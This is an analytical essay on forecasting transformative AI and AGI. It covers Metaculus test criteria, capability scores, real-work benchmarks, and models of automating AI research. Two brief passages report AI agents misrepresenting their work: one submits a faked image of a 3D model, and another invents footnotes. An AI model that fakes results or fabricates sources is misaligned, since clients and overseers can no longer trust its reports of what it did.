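### Whether different milestones can support one floor

Karnofsky acknowledged in a footnote that his table combined probabilities for different milestones. He argued that this mattered little, because every milestone was at least as capable as PASTA, so the probabilities should, if anything, be too low for PASTA. A lower bound on the probability of a harder milestone also holds for an easier one. Davidson's 8 percent for AGI is therefore compatible with more than ten percent for PASTA, and anyone who trusts the survey's 20 percent needs no other evidence for the ten percent lower bound.

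No single forecaster can consistently accept all the figures. Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people would almost certainly qualify as AGI in Davidson's sense, so AGI must be at least about as likely as high-level machine intelligence. Yet the survey gives high-level machine intelligence a 20 percent chance, while Davidson gives AGI only 8 percent. Neither estimate is a mistake, because Davidson deliberately ignored what the surveyed researchers knew about progress in AI. But the figures don't confirm each other just because they are all near 10 percent.

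The milestones in the table also probably aren't all harder than PASTA. Davidson's AGI covers only cognitive tasks. If "all of the human activities" needed for science include handling laboratory equipment, AGI might arrive before PASTA. The biological anchors estimate fits even less well, because affordable computing power isn't a capability. If transformative AI needs that much computing power, the probability that this much becomes affordable is an upper limit on the probability of transformative AI. Treating that limit as an estimate assumes that somebody would promptly train the system and that it would work. If transformative AI needs less computing power than Cotra assumed, that would instead make the estimate too low.

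Estimates for different milestones can still support a single minimum probability for transformative AI, provided that each milestone is harder to reach than transformative AI and that at least one estimate above the minimum is trustworthy. The survey comes closest to meeting the first condition, but Karnofsky saw signs that the researchers weren't thinking very hard about their answers. Davidson's result is useful mainly as evidence against very low probabilities. In his model, a figure below about 5 percent would mostly require an expectation, before AI research began, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years. The case for a probability above ten percent therefore depends mostly on biological anchors and Karnofsky's own judgment.

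### What a broad definition gains and loses

A philanthropist preparing for a transition as large as the industrial revolution has good reason to use a definition that covers any kind of AI that could cause it. Karnofsky wanted his definition to include AI with a narrow range of abilities because its risks and benefits might differ from those of superintelligence and still deserve attention. A broad definition can also raise the estimated probability because it includes more routes to transformative AI. If there are three independent routes, each with a 4 percent chance of succeeding by 2036, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.96³, or 11.5 percent. The increase is smaller if the routes tend to succeed or fail together, and it disappears if they always do.

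The same example shows how to argue against a broad claim. An opponent who proved that one of the three routes was closed would reduce the total to 7.8 percent, below the floor. This works only if the forecaster has listed the routes and given each a probability. A "qualitatively different future" has no such list, so there is always room for a route nobody has thought of.

Some people might argue that the milestone has already been met. The world economy less than tripled between 1760 and 1840, the usual dates for the industrial revolution. At the three percent annual growth typical since 1900, it would grow more than tenfold in eighty years, and much of the recent growth has depended on software. Muehlhauser's six measures suggest the milestone has not been met, since nothing after the first industrial revolution looks comparable on his chart. Karnofsky's comparison doesn't specify which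 measure to use.

It was easier to challenge Karnofsky's forecast than to judge whether the milestone had been reached. He wrote that he would have thought quite differently if the list of unsolved problems had been longer, if expert surveys had put the date for a ten percent chance much later, or if computers had clearly been several decades from matching estimates of the brain's processing power. Critics could have disputed any of these points in 2016 without agreeing on what would count as transformative AI in 2036.

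Later writers have sometimes cited estimates for transformative AI as estimates for AGI, without noting the change. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2025) accuses Open Philanthropy of letting overly long timelines control its funding. He rejects the defence that people there had conceded a "10% AGI probability by 2036", comparing that concession to telling passengers on a sinking ship that there is a ten percent chance of it sinking as early as next week. One respondent credits Open Philanthropy with acting on a "non-trivial chance of AGI within 2 decades" when nearly everyone else thought AGI was far away. Both write "AGI", but Karnofsky's ten percent was for transformative AI, which by his definition could arrive without AGI.

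## AGI defined by tests: crowd forecasts under fixed criteria

People who write "AGI" rather than Karnofsky's "transformative AI" often leave the term undefined. Metaculus defines it by tests in two questions, each with more than 1,700 forecasters. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) is the easier one, posted in January 2020. The harder one, about "general" AI, followed in August. Each question has four conditions, and a single system must meet all of them.

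| Type of ability | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio files |
| Language and knowledge | Score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas | Score at least 75% in every subject, and 90% on average, on a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects |
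| Technical skill | Reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, from images of the pages | Solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
| Control | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions, using robotic hardware |

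The explainer *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* quotes Metaculus's description of the easier tasks as "easily completable by a typical college-educated human". The Loebner Prize was a contest for chatbots, and no program ever won its silver medal, which required passing for human in a written conversation. A Winograd schema is a sentence with a pronoun that readers can interpret only if they know something about the world. For example, in "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" refers to the trophy.

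Metaculus also requires the system to be "unified", so that a bundle of specialised programs behind one interface does not qualify. A unified system could, for instance, explain its answer to a mathematics problem, and could also name the objects on the screen while playing the game.

### What the crowd expects

In July 2026, the Metaculus median for weakly general AI was 3 September 2027, with a 25 percent chance by late September 2026 and a 75 percent chance by November 2029. The forecast for general AI mentioned earlier has a median of November 2030 and reaches 75 percent in October 2036. This implies slightly less than a 75 percent chance by May 2036, when Karnofsky's twenty years end, and slightly more by the end of that year. The probability of weakly general AI by 2036 must be higher, because that forecast reaches 75 percent seven years earlier.

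In October 2025, the median forecast for general AI was June 2033, and the 75 percent date was June 2045. Over the next nine months, the median moved about two and a half years earlier, and the 75 percent date moved almost nine years earlier. Forecasters had mainly lowered the probability they gave to a very long delay.

The Decoder, a technology news site, once reported a median forecast of January 2026 for the easier question, about 25 years earlier than the crowd had expected in early 2020. January 2026 passed without a qualifying system, and at one point that year Metaculus showed a median of June 2028.

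The crowd's date for weakly general AI moved later, but slow progress in AI is an unlikely explanation. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that most people had expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress most. This suggests that the four conditions for weakly general AI measure something other than the general pace of progress.

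### The game and the model car

A question with four conditions resolves only when a system meets the last of them, so the date depends mostly on the hardest.

For weakly general AI, the hardest condition appears to be the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. gentic.news' *The Threshold of Weak AGI* reports that, by the count of Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI and work, GPT-3 met the language condition, GPT-4 met the mathematics condition, and only the 1984 Atari game remained. In the betting market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader bet "no" because of the game and the requirement for a unified system. A player has to explore, plan and remember to get through the game, and AI companies have little commercial reason to train a chatbot to do it within 100 hours of play.

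The Turing test may be a bigger obstacle than Mollick's tally implies. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) called it the hardest of the four conditions because it is the only adversarial one. Metaculus's administrators have said they expect reasonably well-informed judges, so fooling strangers for five minutes would not be enough. If Metaculus dropped the game condition, the question could resolve quickly, but somebody would still have to organise a suitable Turing test and a model would have to pass it.

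The knowledge and programming conditions for general AI now look easy. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes models that formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours and helped engineers with software migrations they could not otherwise have completed. The company also reports substantial progress on robotics evaluations. But assembling a detailed model car takes dexterity as well as reasoning, and a company can lead in software without attempting it. That condition will therefore probably take the longest to meet, though passing a two-hour test by hostile judges could also take a while.

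Dropping the car condition would matter much more for near dates than for 2036. Removing a condition can only raise the probability. The crowd's forecast is 25 percent for March 2028 and 75 percent for October 2036, so the first could rise by up to 75 points and the second by at most 25. Suppose a forecaster agrees with the crowd and also thinks a system has a 60 percent chance of meeting the other three conditions by March 2028 and a 90 percent chance by October 2036. For that forecaster, dropping the car condition would add 35 points for 2028 and 15 for 2036. The probability by 2036 is far above ten percent with or without the car condition.

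### Too strict, too lax, and perhaps unread

The robotics condition makes the harder question too strict for anyone interested in AI's effects. An AI system that could do every desk job, including AI research, would not qualify if it could not assemble the car. One forecaster has since written a replacement question for Metaculus that requires only a long Turing test.

The question is also too lax, because none of its conditions requires a system to run a project alone for weeks or to discover anything new. A Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, put the chance that it is at 76 percent. The market's creator worried that a rigid model, unable to develop new capabilities for itself, might still pass. Very little money was at stake, and the creator will settle the market by personal judgment, so the figure is better evidence that people have this worry than that they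 are right.

The easier question has the same weakness. The forum post *None of these indicators actually imply…* describes how someone could fine-tune one language model on SAT problems, Winograd schemas and *Montezuma's Revenge*. The same network would handle all three, so it would count as unified, but the training would probably make it worse at unrelated tasks. Passing would then be stronger evidence of preparation for the tests than of general ability.

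Forecasters may not be thinking about the conditions at all. In October 2025, the page for Anthony's question listed five "top key factors" that might affect the date. The two with the most votes were a Chinese war against Taiwan and an AI enrolling at an arts university in Vienna (apparently a joke). The other three were the reliability of AI agents, power-grid delays combined with chip export controls, and long-term contracts for computing capacity. None mentioned the video game, the Turing test or either of the other conditions.

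Another Metaculus question provides similar evidence. Forecasters estimate how many months will pass between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI, and in July 2026 their median was 28. Adding that to the weak AGI median of September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the median for general AI. This order looks odd, because a superintelligent system should easily meet the criteria for general AI. The comparison is rough, since different people answered the questions and adding medians tends to give too early a date. Still, the short gap makes more sense if forecasters imagine "weak AGI" as a near-human mind than if they imagine a chatbot that can explore every room of an Atari game.

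If many forecasters respond to the label "AGI", the 75 percent is partly a forecast of whatever they mean by the term. In that case, the figure is not a precise estimate for the four conditions, and subtracting the effect of the robot condition would not correct it.

Forecasts without any criteria are even harder to use. On 6 September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted "AGI has arrived" after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered no evidence and no definitions. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, makes the same complaint about the *State of AI Report 2026*, whose nine predictions for the following year end with "AGI 2027". The report's publishers grade their predictions each year, and they counted two of the previous ten as right,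 five as partly right and three as wrong. They have given no definition for grading this one. The Metaculus criteria are arbitrary in places, but people with different views of intelligence can still agree on whether a robot has built the car.

### A score based on human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) aims for less arbitrary criteria. It defines AGI as AI with at least the range of mental abilities of a well-educated adult, and at least the same skill in each. The abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification that psychologists developed from more than a century of human intelligence testing. There are ten broad abilities, each worth ten points, and a system that scores all 100 points counts as AGI.

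GPT-4 (2023) scored 27, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, nine points for general knowledge, and seven for reasoning about new problems. It did worse on hearing (six), working memory, vision and accurate recall (four each), and speed (three). Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to learn something new and still remember it days later.

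At the average rate of improvement between the two models, a system would reach 100 around early 2029. That extrapolation is unreliable because memory storage accounts for ten of the missing points and had not improved. Hendrycks and colleagues consider memory storage perhaps the most significant bottleneck. They argue that developers partly hide this weakness by giving models very long inputs, which works for a large codebase but not for weeks of accumulated experience. In October 2025, they thought a score of 100 was unlikely within a year.

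Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the equal weights are a choice. They recommend reporting all ten scores because a system with no long-term memory could score 90 in total and still be badly impaired. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes an alternative based on how balanced the abilities are. The result also depends heavily on the type of average used. A geometric mean, for example, multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero. GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both score zero on this measure because each has a zero in at least one ability.

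*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) compares several definitions of AGI and rates this one highly for its measurement methods and its clear choice of a well-educated adult as the standard. It also notes that the definition does not specify whether a system may wait for a person to prompt it at each step, which a forecaster interested in jobs would need to know. Even in June 2026, this assessment relied on the 2025 scores, which provide little information about the much stronger models released since.

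Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score does not directly predict automation. They use separate terms for AI that can conduct all AI research without people ("Recursive AI") and AI that does almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people ("Replacement AI"). They also note that some strategically important kinds of AI could arrive before or after AGI. Under their definition, a system could automate much of AI research and still fall short of AGI because it lacks the hearing or reaction speed of an ordinary adult.

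### Passing tests and doing jobs

Tests made from real work ought to predict economic effects better. With the help of hundreds of experts, OpenAI built one called GDPval from realistic tasks in a wide range of occupations. A model's score is the share of tasks on which its work is at least as good as a human professional's.

*How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, pointed out that GPT-5.2 had matched the experts by February 2026 but the effects on the economy were still small. OpenAI later reported that GPT-5.5 won or tied on 84.9 percent of tasks. Epoch AI attributes the gap between test results and economic effects to a problem that affects most benchmarks. Researchers want to run them quickly and often, so they choose tasks with clear instructions and a definite end, and much real work has neither.

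Epoch researcher Anson Ho tried the best available agents on three tasks from his own job, and they failed all three. One built a working web interface for an economic model but got many of the numbers wrong. Another wrote an article with so many small errors that Ho would rather have started again. A third copied an article from one website to another and invented the footnotes. Ho gave a date for each task by which he thought AI had even odds of managing it, ranging from late 2027 to early 2029, but he did not expect to lose his job then. He argued that when AI takes over one task, the job shifts to other work, and that people who describe a job as "just doing Y" will tend to forecast its automation too early.

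Epoch later expanded the experiment, and Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent against the standards Epoch applies to its staff. In November, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models fully met those standards on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more than GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two were roughly tied on Epoch's index of ordinary benchmarks. The index therefore did not reflect a large difference in the two models' usefulness, at least to Epoch.

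The Remote Labor Index goes further by testing AI on complete freelance projects. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI collected 240 of them in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours. Human reviewers compare each AI submission with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work.

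When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1 percent, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2.

Part of this gain came from how the models were run, not from better models. For the July tests, the Center for AI Safety added a second agent that inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for correction. It also allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models. The gain is still real, because a business could use the same methods.

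GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals on 84.9 percent of GDPval tasks but produced acceptable work on only 6.3 percent of the freelance projects in the index. Part of the gap arises because many of those projects involve design, audio or video, which are hard for language models. The projects are also longer than GDPval tasks and require the agent to notice its own mistakes. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted a faked image of the finished object, and a reviewer could detect the fake only by opening the 3D model.

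A success rate does not include the work of checking an agent's output. The Center for AI Safety tried using AI reviewers, which overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold. A client using an agent that succeeds 41 percent of the time still needs someone who can recognise the failures, often with specialised software. Adoption could therefore be slow at first and then speed up considerably once failures are rare enough that clients stop checking everything.

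### From a passed test to an economic effect

The Metaculus crowd's 75 percent chance of general AI by October 2036 is so far above ten percent that a ten percent floor for that milestone holds even if the crowd is far too optimistic. The forecast does not establish the same floor for transformative AI. If transformative AI can come only after a system passes the four tests, a ten percent chance of it by October 2036 requires it to follow by that date in at least 13 percent of the cases in which a system passes by then (0.10 divided by 0.75). In a third of those cases, the system passes after November 2030, which leaves less than six years for transformative AI to follow. Someone who expects adoption to take decades could therefore accept the whole Metaculus forecast and still reject Karnofsky's ten percent, if the transition has to happen by October 2036.

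AI could be transformative without passing the tests. AI without robotic skill might speed up science or take over most office work while the Metaculus question remained open. The 25 percent probability that forecasters assign to dates after October 2036 is therefore not the probability that AI will have had little effect by then.

If a system passed the tests, we could rule out some explanations for a long delay, such as AI being unable to hold an informed conversation or handle small objects. We still wouldn't know whether the system could complete a month's work unsupervised, or whether firms would find it cheap and reliable enough to use. The rise from 2.5 to 41.3 percent on the Remote Labor Index is better evidence on those questions than a forecast date for passing the *Montezuma's Revenge* test. It also makes large economic effects by 2036 seem more likely than one would guess from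 the small effects seen when models first matched experts on GDPval.

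## Automation of AI research: models and successive thresholds

AI could take over AI research without passing Metaculus's robotics test, because researchers write code, run experiments on computers and decide what to try next, none of which requires a robot. The milestone also counts as reached once it happens inside one company, without wide adoption or a wait for a statistical agency's figures. That company would already have the newest models, the computers to run them and a commercial reason to use them. For these reasons, the automation of AI research gets the highest near-term probabilities of the four kinds of milestone.

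The choice of forecasters also raises the estimated probabilities. The most detailed forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, whose members already expected fast progress when they published *AI 2027*. If their median date for a research milestone is earlier than the Metaculus median for general AI, the difference in definitions probably explains only part of the gap.

### Coder, researcher, expert

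The Automated Coder is the easiest to reach of the project's three main thresholds and roughly matches Cotra's parity applied to coding alone. A company that could do without its software engineers might still need people to choose experiments and notice when a result makes no sense.

The superhuman AI researcher takes over those jobs too. Lifland and colleagues place it roughly at the point where a company would rather rely on AI with no human researchers than have a team of the world's best researchers with no AI. This threshold is harder to reach because the work includes what forecasters call research taste, the judgment about which experiments are worth the computing time. The AIs also have to beat the best researchers anywhere, not just the company's own staff.

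Top-Expert-Dominating AI extends this to virtually all other cognitive work, from law to chip design. It could automate every white-collar job but might be unable to do physical work such as plumbing.

The definitions don't guarantee that the thresholds arrive in this order. The "virtually all" tasks required of Top-Expert-Dominating AI could exclude AI research, and a team of AIs with excellent judgment might beat the best researchers despite mediocre coding. Neither seems likely, so in practice Top-Expert-Dominating AI should be no more likely by any given date than the superhuman AI researcher, which should be no more likely than the Automated Coder.

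### Three ways of dating the Automated Coder

The AI Futures Project's model simulates the growth of "effective compute", which is computing power multiplied by software efficiency. The difficult step is deciding how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires. The August version, described in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, has three methods for this.

The original method uses the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead list two large weaknesses: nobody knows what task length would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite length would, and people disagree about whether task length is growing faster than exponentially. That disagreement alone could move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049, according to Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a non-profit that evaluates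 AI models.

The method they now prefer is based on how much AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. They estimate today's speed-up and how fast it is growing, then extrapolate to the level at which the engineers would no longer be needed.

The remaining method uses the annualised revenue of the leading AI developer. This revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The forecasters extrapolate revenue and guess how much a company would be earning when it first built an Automated Coder. Revenue is easy to observe, but it also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power the company sets aside for customers. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, and the forecasters expected this growth to slow, with a median estimate of five- to sevenfold.

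The simple version of the speed-up method needs only three numbers. Kokotajlo's medians in August were a current speed-up of 2x, a doubling time of five months and a required speed-up of 20x. The quantity that doubles is the excess over 1, because a speed-up of 1x means AI gives no help at all. The excess is therefore 1 now and must reach 19, which takes

5 × log₂(19 / 1) ≈ 5 × 4.25 ≈ 21 months.

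From mid-August 2026, the speed-up would be 3x in January 2027, 5x in June, 9x in November and 17x in April 2028, reaching 20x in May.

The same formula shows how much each input matters.

| Speed-up now | Doubling time of the excess | Speed-up needed | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | May 2028 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | September 2028 |
| 1.2x | 5 months | 20x | May 2029 |
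| 2x | 10 months | 20x | March 2030 |
| 1.04x | 10 months | 20x | January 2034 |

The 32x in the second row is the median requirement in the full model. The 1.04x in the last row is Kokotajlo's approximate lower bound for the current speed-up, and even with a doubling time twice as long as his, the Automated Coder arrives before 2036. With his other two inputs, the date falls after the end of 2036 only if the excess takes about 29 months or longer to double. These results assume that growth stays exponential until engineers become dispensable, which matters more for a forecast about 2036 than the exact inputs do.

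In the full model, the doubling time gets shorter as the Automated Coder approaches. The model assumes that the share of coding tasks AI can do follows an S-shaped curve. It also includes expected changes in computing power and staff, as well as the effect of AI on the pace of research.

All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which struck him and made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than three separate measurements would be, because he guessed the inputs to all three methods. He says he did not work out the results in his head before choosing the inputs, but the AI Futures Project concedes that its members may have unknowingly chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views.

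As a further check, he compared actual progress with the *AI 2027* scenario. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised that estimate to about 75 percent. The scenario has coding fully automated at the start of 2027, 1.75 years after publication. At 75 percent of the scenario's pace, this would take 2.33 years, until mid-2027.

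Second Thoughts, a blog, objected that the overall figure came mostly from things like benchmark scores and data centre construction. By the forecasters' own estimate, the speed-up from AI was only 17 percent of what they had predicted. The forecasters replied that the leading companies' revenue had since risen above the scenario's prediction. That is some evidence that customers find the models useful, but it doesn't directly address how much the models help researchers. The forecasters have also acknowledged that they lowered their estimate of the speed-up at the scenario's starting point, which accounts for part of the shortfall.

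### The August forecasts

The three forecasters then adjusted the model's results by judgment.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Halstead's version of the model estimated a 70 percent chance of the Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90 percent by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60 and 80 percent. Lifland's forecast has the longest tail by far, with a 10 percent chance that the milestone arrives after October 2070. But it also gives a 10 percent chance that it arrives by June 2027, almost nine years before Karnofsky's period ends.

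These dates assume the fastest technically feasible development, which the forecasters thought more informative than guessing the chance of various slowdowns. Some of their earlier forecasts may have allowed for slowdowns, so this difference in assumptions could explain part of any gap between an older forecast and an August one.

If Halstead's 80 percent for the Automated Coder holds only when nobody slows development down, the overall probability by January 2035 would still not easily fall below ten percent. The chance of no slowdown would have to be below 12.5 percent. Even then, many slowdowns would delay the milestone by only a year or two, which would still leave time for it to arrive before 2036.

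Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the three, gave a later threshold, the superhuman AI researcher, a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. Halstead capped the time between the Automated Coder and Top-Expert-Dominating AI in each simulation, choosing the cap at random from two years, five years, ten years and no limit. He did this because the model leaves out the help AI would give in designing and producing chips, which would make a wait of more than five years quite unlikely. In a quarter of simulations he also set a minimum of six months, to allow for steps in real research that nobody can speed up.

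These assumptions give a lower bound on the probability of Top-Expert-Dominating AI by January 2035. Halstead gives the Automated Coder a 60 percent chance by January 2030, and in half of his simulations Top-Expert-Dominating AI has to follow within five years. The probability is therefore at least 30 percent, before counting other ways it could arrive in time. This bound depends almost entirely on the caps, which are Halstead's judgment and not an output of the model.

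### METR's simpler model

Kwa thought the AI Futures Project's model, which has 33 parameters, was too complicated and too sensitive to task length. In February 2026 he built an eight-parameter model in about fifteen hours and described it in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*.

His milestone is the automation of more than 99 percent of the tasks in AI research and development. The share that AI can do, f, rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. People work only on the remaining tasks, so they can spend 1/(1 − f) times as much effort on each. At 50 percent automation that doubles the effort per task, and at 99 percent it multiplies it by a hundred. Software then improves at the rate

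S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β),

where S is the efficiency of the software, L is human labour and C is computing power. The exponents α and ζ determine how much extra labour and computing power help, and β how quickly further improvements become harder to find.

Kwa assumed that AI could already do between 25 and 50 percent of the tasks in January 2026 and that software efficiency was growing fivefold a year. He also assumed that computing power would grow 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly afterwards, while human labour would double every year until 2029 and then grow by ten percent a year. He describes these inputs as basically educated guesses, taken from other models and from asking around.

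A rough calculation shows why the result falls in the early 2030s. Effective compute was growing 5 × 2.6 = 13-fold a year. Suppose AI can do half the tasks at the start of 2026, and that raising this to 73 percent takes a twentyfold increase in effective compute. Each further twentyfold increase multiplies the ratio of automated to remaining tasks by the same factor, about 2.7. Getting from 50 to 99 percent takes about 4.6 such increases, or 5.4 years at a constant rate, which gives mid-2031. The full simulation also includes slower growth in computing power, diminishing returns and the speedup from automation. Its median is late 2032 in Kwa's summary, but mid-2032 elsewhere in the same note.

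He made three assumptions that he considers conservative: capabilities never grow faster than exponentially (although task length might), AI never automates every task, and progress on one task can't make up for a lack of progress on another. He also left out research taste as a separate skill. His simplification of how labour and computing power combine, however, makes the dates earlier.

If automation never reaches 100 percent, as assumed here, the Automated Coder as the AI Futures Project defines it would never arrive. When some tasks always need people and no other work can replace those tasks, a company that fired all its researchers would make no progress, so it would never prefer to fire them, even with 99.9 percent automation. Kwa nevertheless treats his results as a forecast of roughly that threshold or the superhuman AI researcher. He is probably right to for most purposes, since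 a company with 99 percent automation would have been transformed whether or not it kept a few indispensable people, though anyone settling a bet would have to choose between the definitions.

The forecast depends most on how quickly improvements become harder to find and how much more capable AI must become to automate the next share of the work. Kwa found that both would have to be unfavourable to push the date past 2036. He concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before then "unless AI progress hits a wall or is deliberately slowed". By a wall he means something like slower growth in computing power and staff from about 2030, no new architectures, and nothing else that companies find worth spending their resources on.

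That exception could account for a fair amount of probability, and Kwa can't test the model against the past, because AI did very little of the research before 2025. He writes that the outcome by 2035, with research output 300 to 3,000 times higher, would clearly be transformative AI. An increase that large would very likely lead to transformative AI, but his model doesn't include the wider economy, so we can't use it to estimate how long the rest of Karnofsky's transition would take.

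### The speed-up at Anthropic

Neither model was based on much direct evidence of how AI was affecting the pace of research inside a leading company. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provided some. Over eleven weeks, METR staff examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The METR staff took no payment from Anthropic.

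They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. The main measurement was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to 新智元's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), the yearly gain on this index had risen from about 15 points to about 29, or 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

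Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations that METR offered for the lower figure. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, in which case some of the apparent acceleration is not real, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

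AI's share of the acceleration is even less certain. METR guessed that it was perhaps 80 percent, and that other causes were more important when the acceleration began in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. Readers can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

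The result is still a big change from the figures used in the August forecasts. If AI caused 80 percent of an increase in the pace of progress from 1 to 1.9, AI's contribution makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72), the figure Lifland and colleagues also derive from the assessment. They stress that this is a much bigger effect than making employees 1.7 times as productive, because research also depends on computing power. With a labour exponent of 0.25 in Kwa's model, for example, doubling everyone's productivity would raise research output by only 19 percent, and raising output 1.7-fold would take about eight times the effective labour.

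### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic has its own threshold for this kind of acceleration. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the threshold is met when AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. This is much easier to reach than the Automated Coder, since the pace could double while the company still needed all its engineers.

In its public August risk report, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, but one of less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but the company also considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would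 have been more informative than "less than two".

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which METR treats as an early warning.

Anthropic's position then changed within days. In an amended prospectus for its share offering, the company warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, it stated in the documentation for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, but that this assessment was uncertain. On 10 November, it announced in a second amendment that it had met the threshold. It based this decision on its overall pace of progress and the models it expected to build, not on its observations of current ones. Zinner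 points out that the model documentation and the second amendment are compatible, because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the direction of the company's research.

Whether Anthropic has doubled its pace of progress therefore depends on the definition, even for people who agree on all the evidence. On METR's central benchmark estimate, the total speed-up is 1.9, too close to two for the difference to matter. The part caused by AI is about 1.7, which falls short. Expected progress meets the threshold, but Mythos 5.2 alone does not. A forecasting question worded only as "AI has doubled the pace of AI research by the end of 2026" could lead to a dispute over which definition was intended.

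The same ambiguity could affect the Automated Coder. Its definition depends on which of two options a company would prefer, but the company will probably never have to choose, so outsiders might have to rely on what it says. Anthropic's case suggests that a company's answer could change depending on whether it is describing its current model or one it expects to have.

### The November revision

Lifland and colleagues revised the August forecasts less than three months later, mainly because of METR's assessment. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the chance of AI speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November 2026 had been less than four percent. If METR was right, actual progress was now five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

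They used several methods to estimate the date of the superhuman AI researcher.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate of progress in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolate the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extrapolate the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extrapolate how much each point on the capabilities index adds to the speed-up | July or December 2027 |
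| Keep only the full model's simulations that match a 1.7x acceleration | February 2027 |

The last method gives the earliest date partly because, in the simulations it keeps, AI tends to have better research taste already, typically equal to a median human researcher's. When the forecasters also required the acceleration to have been only 1.2x in May, the date moved later. They cite a toy model by Davidson in which superintelligence arrives in about a year if software improvements alone can keep progress accelerating.

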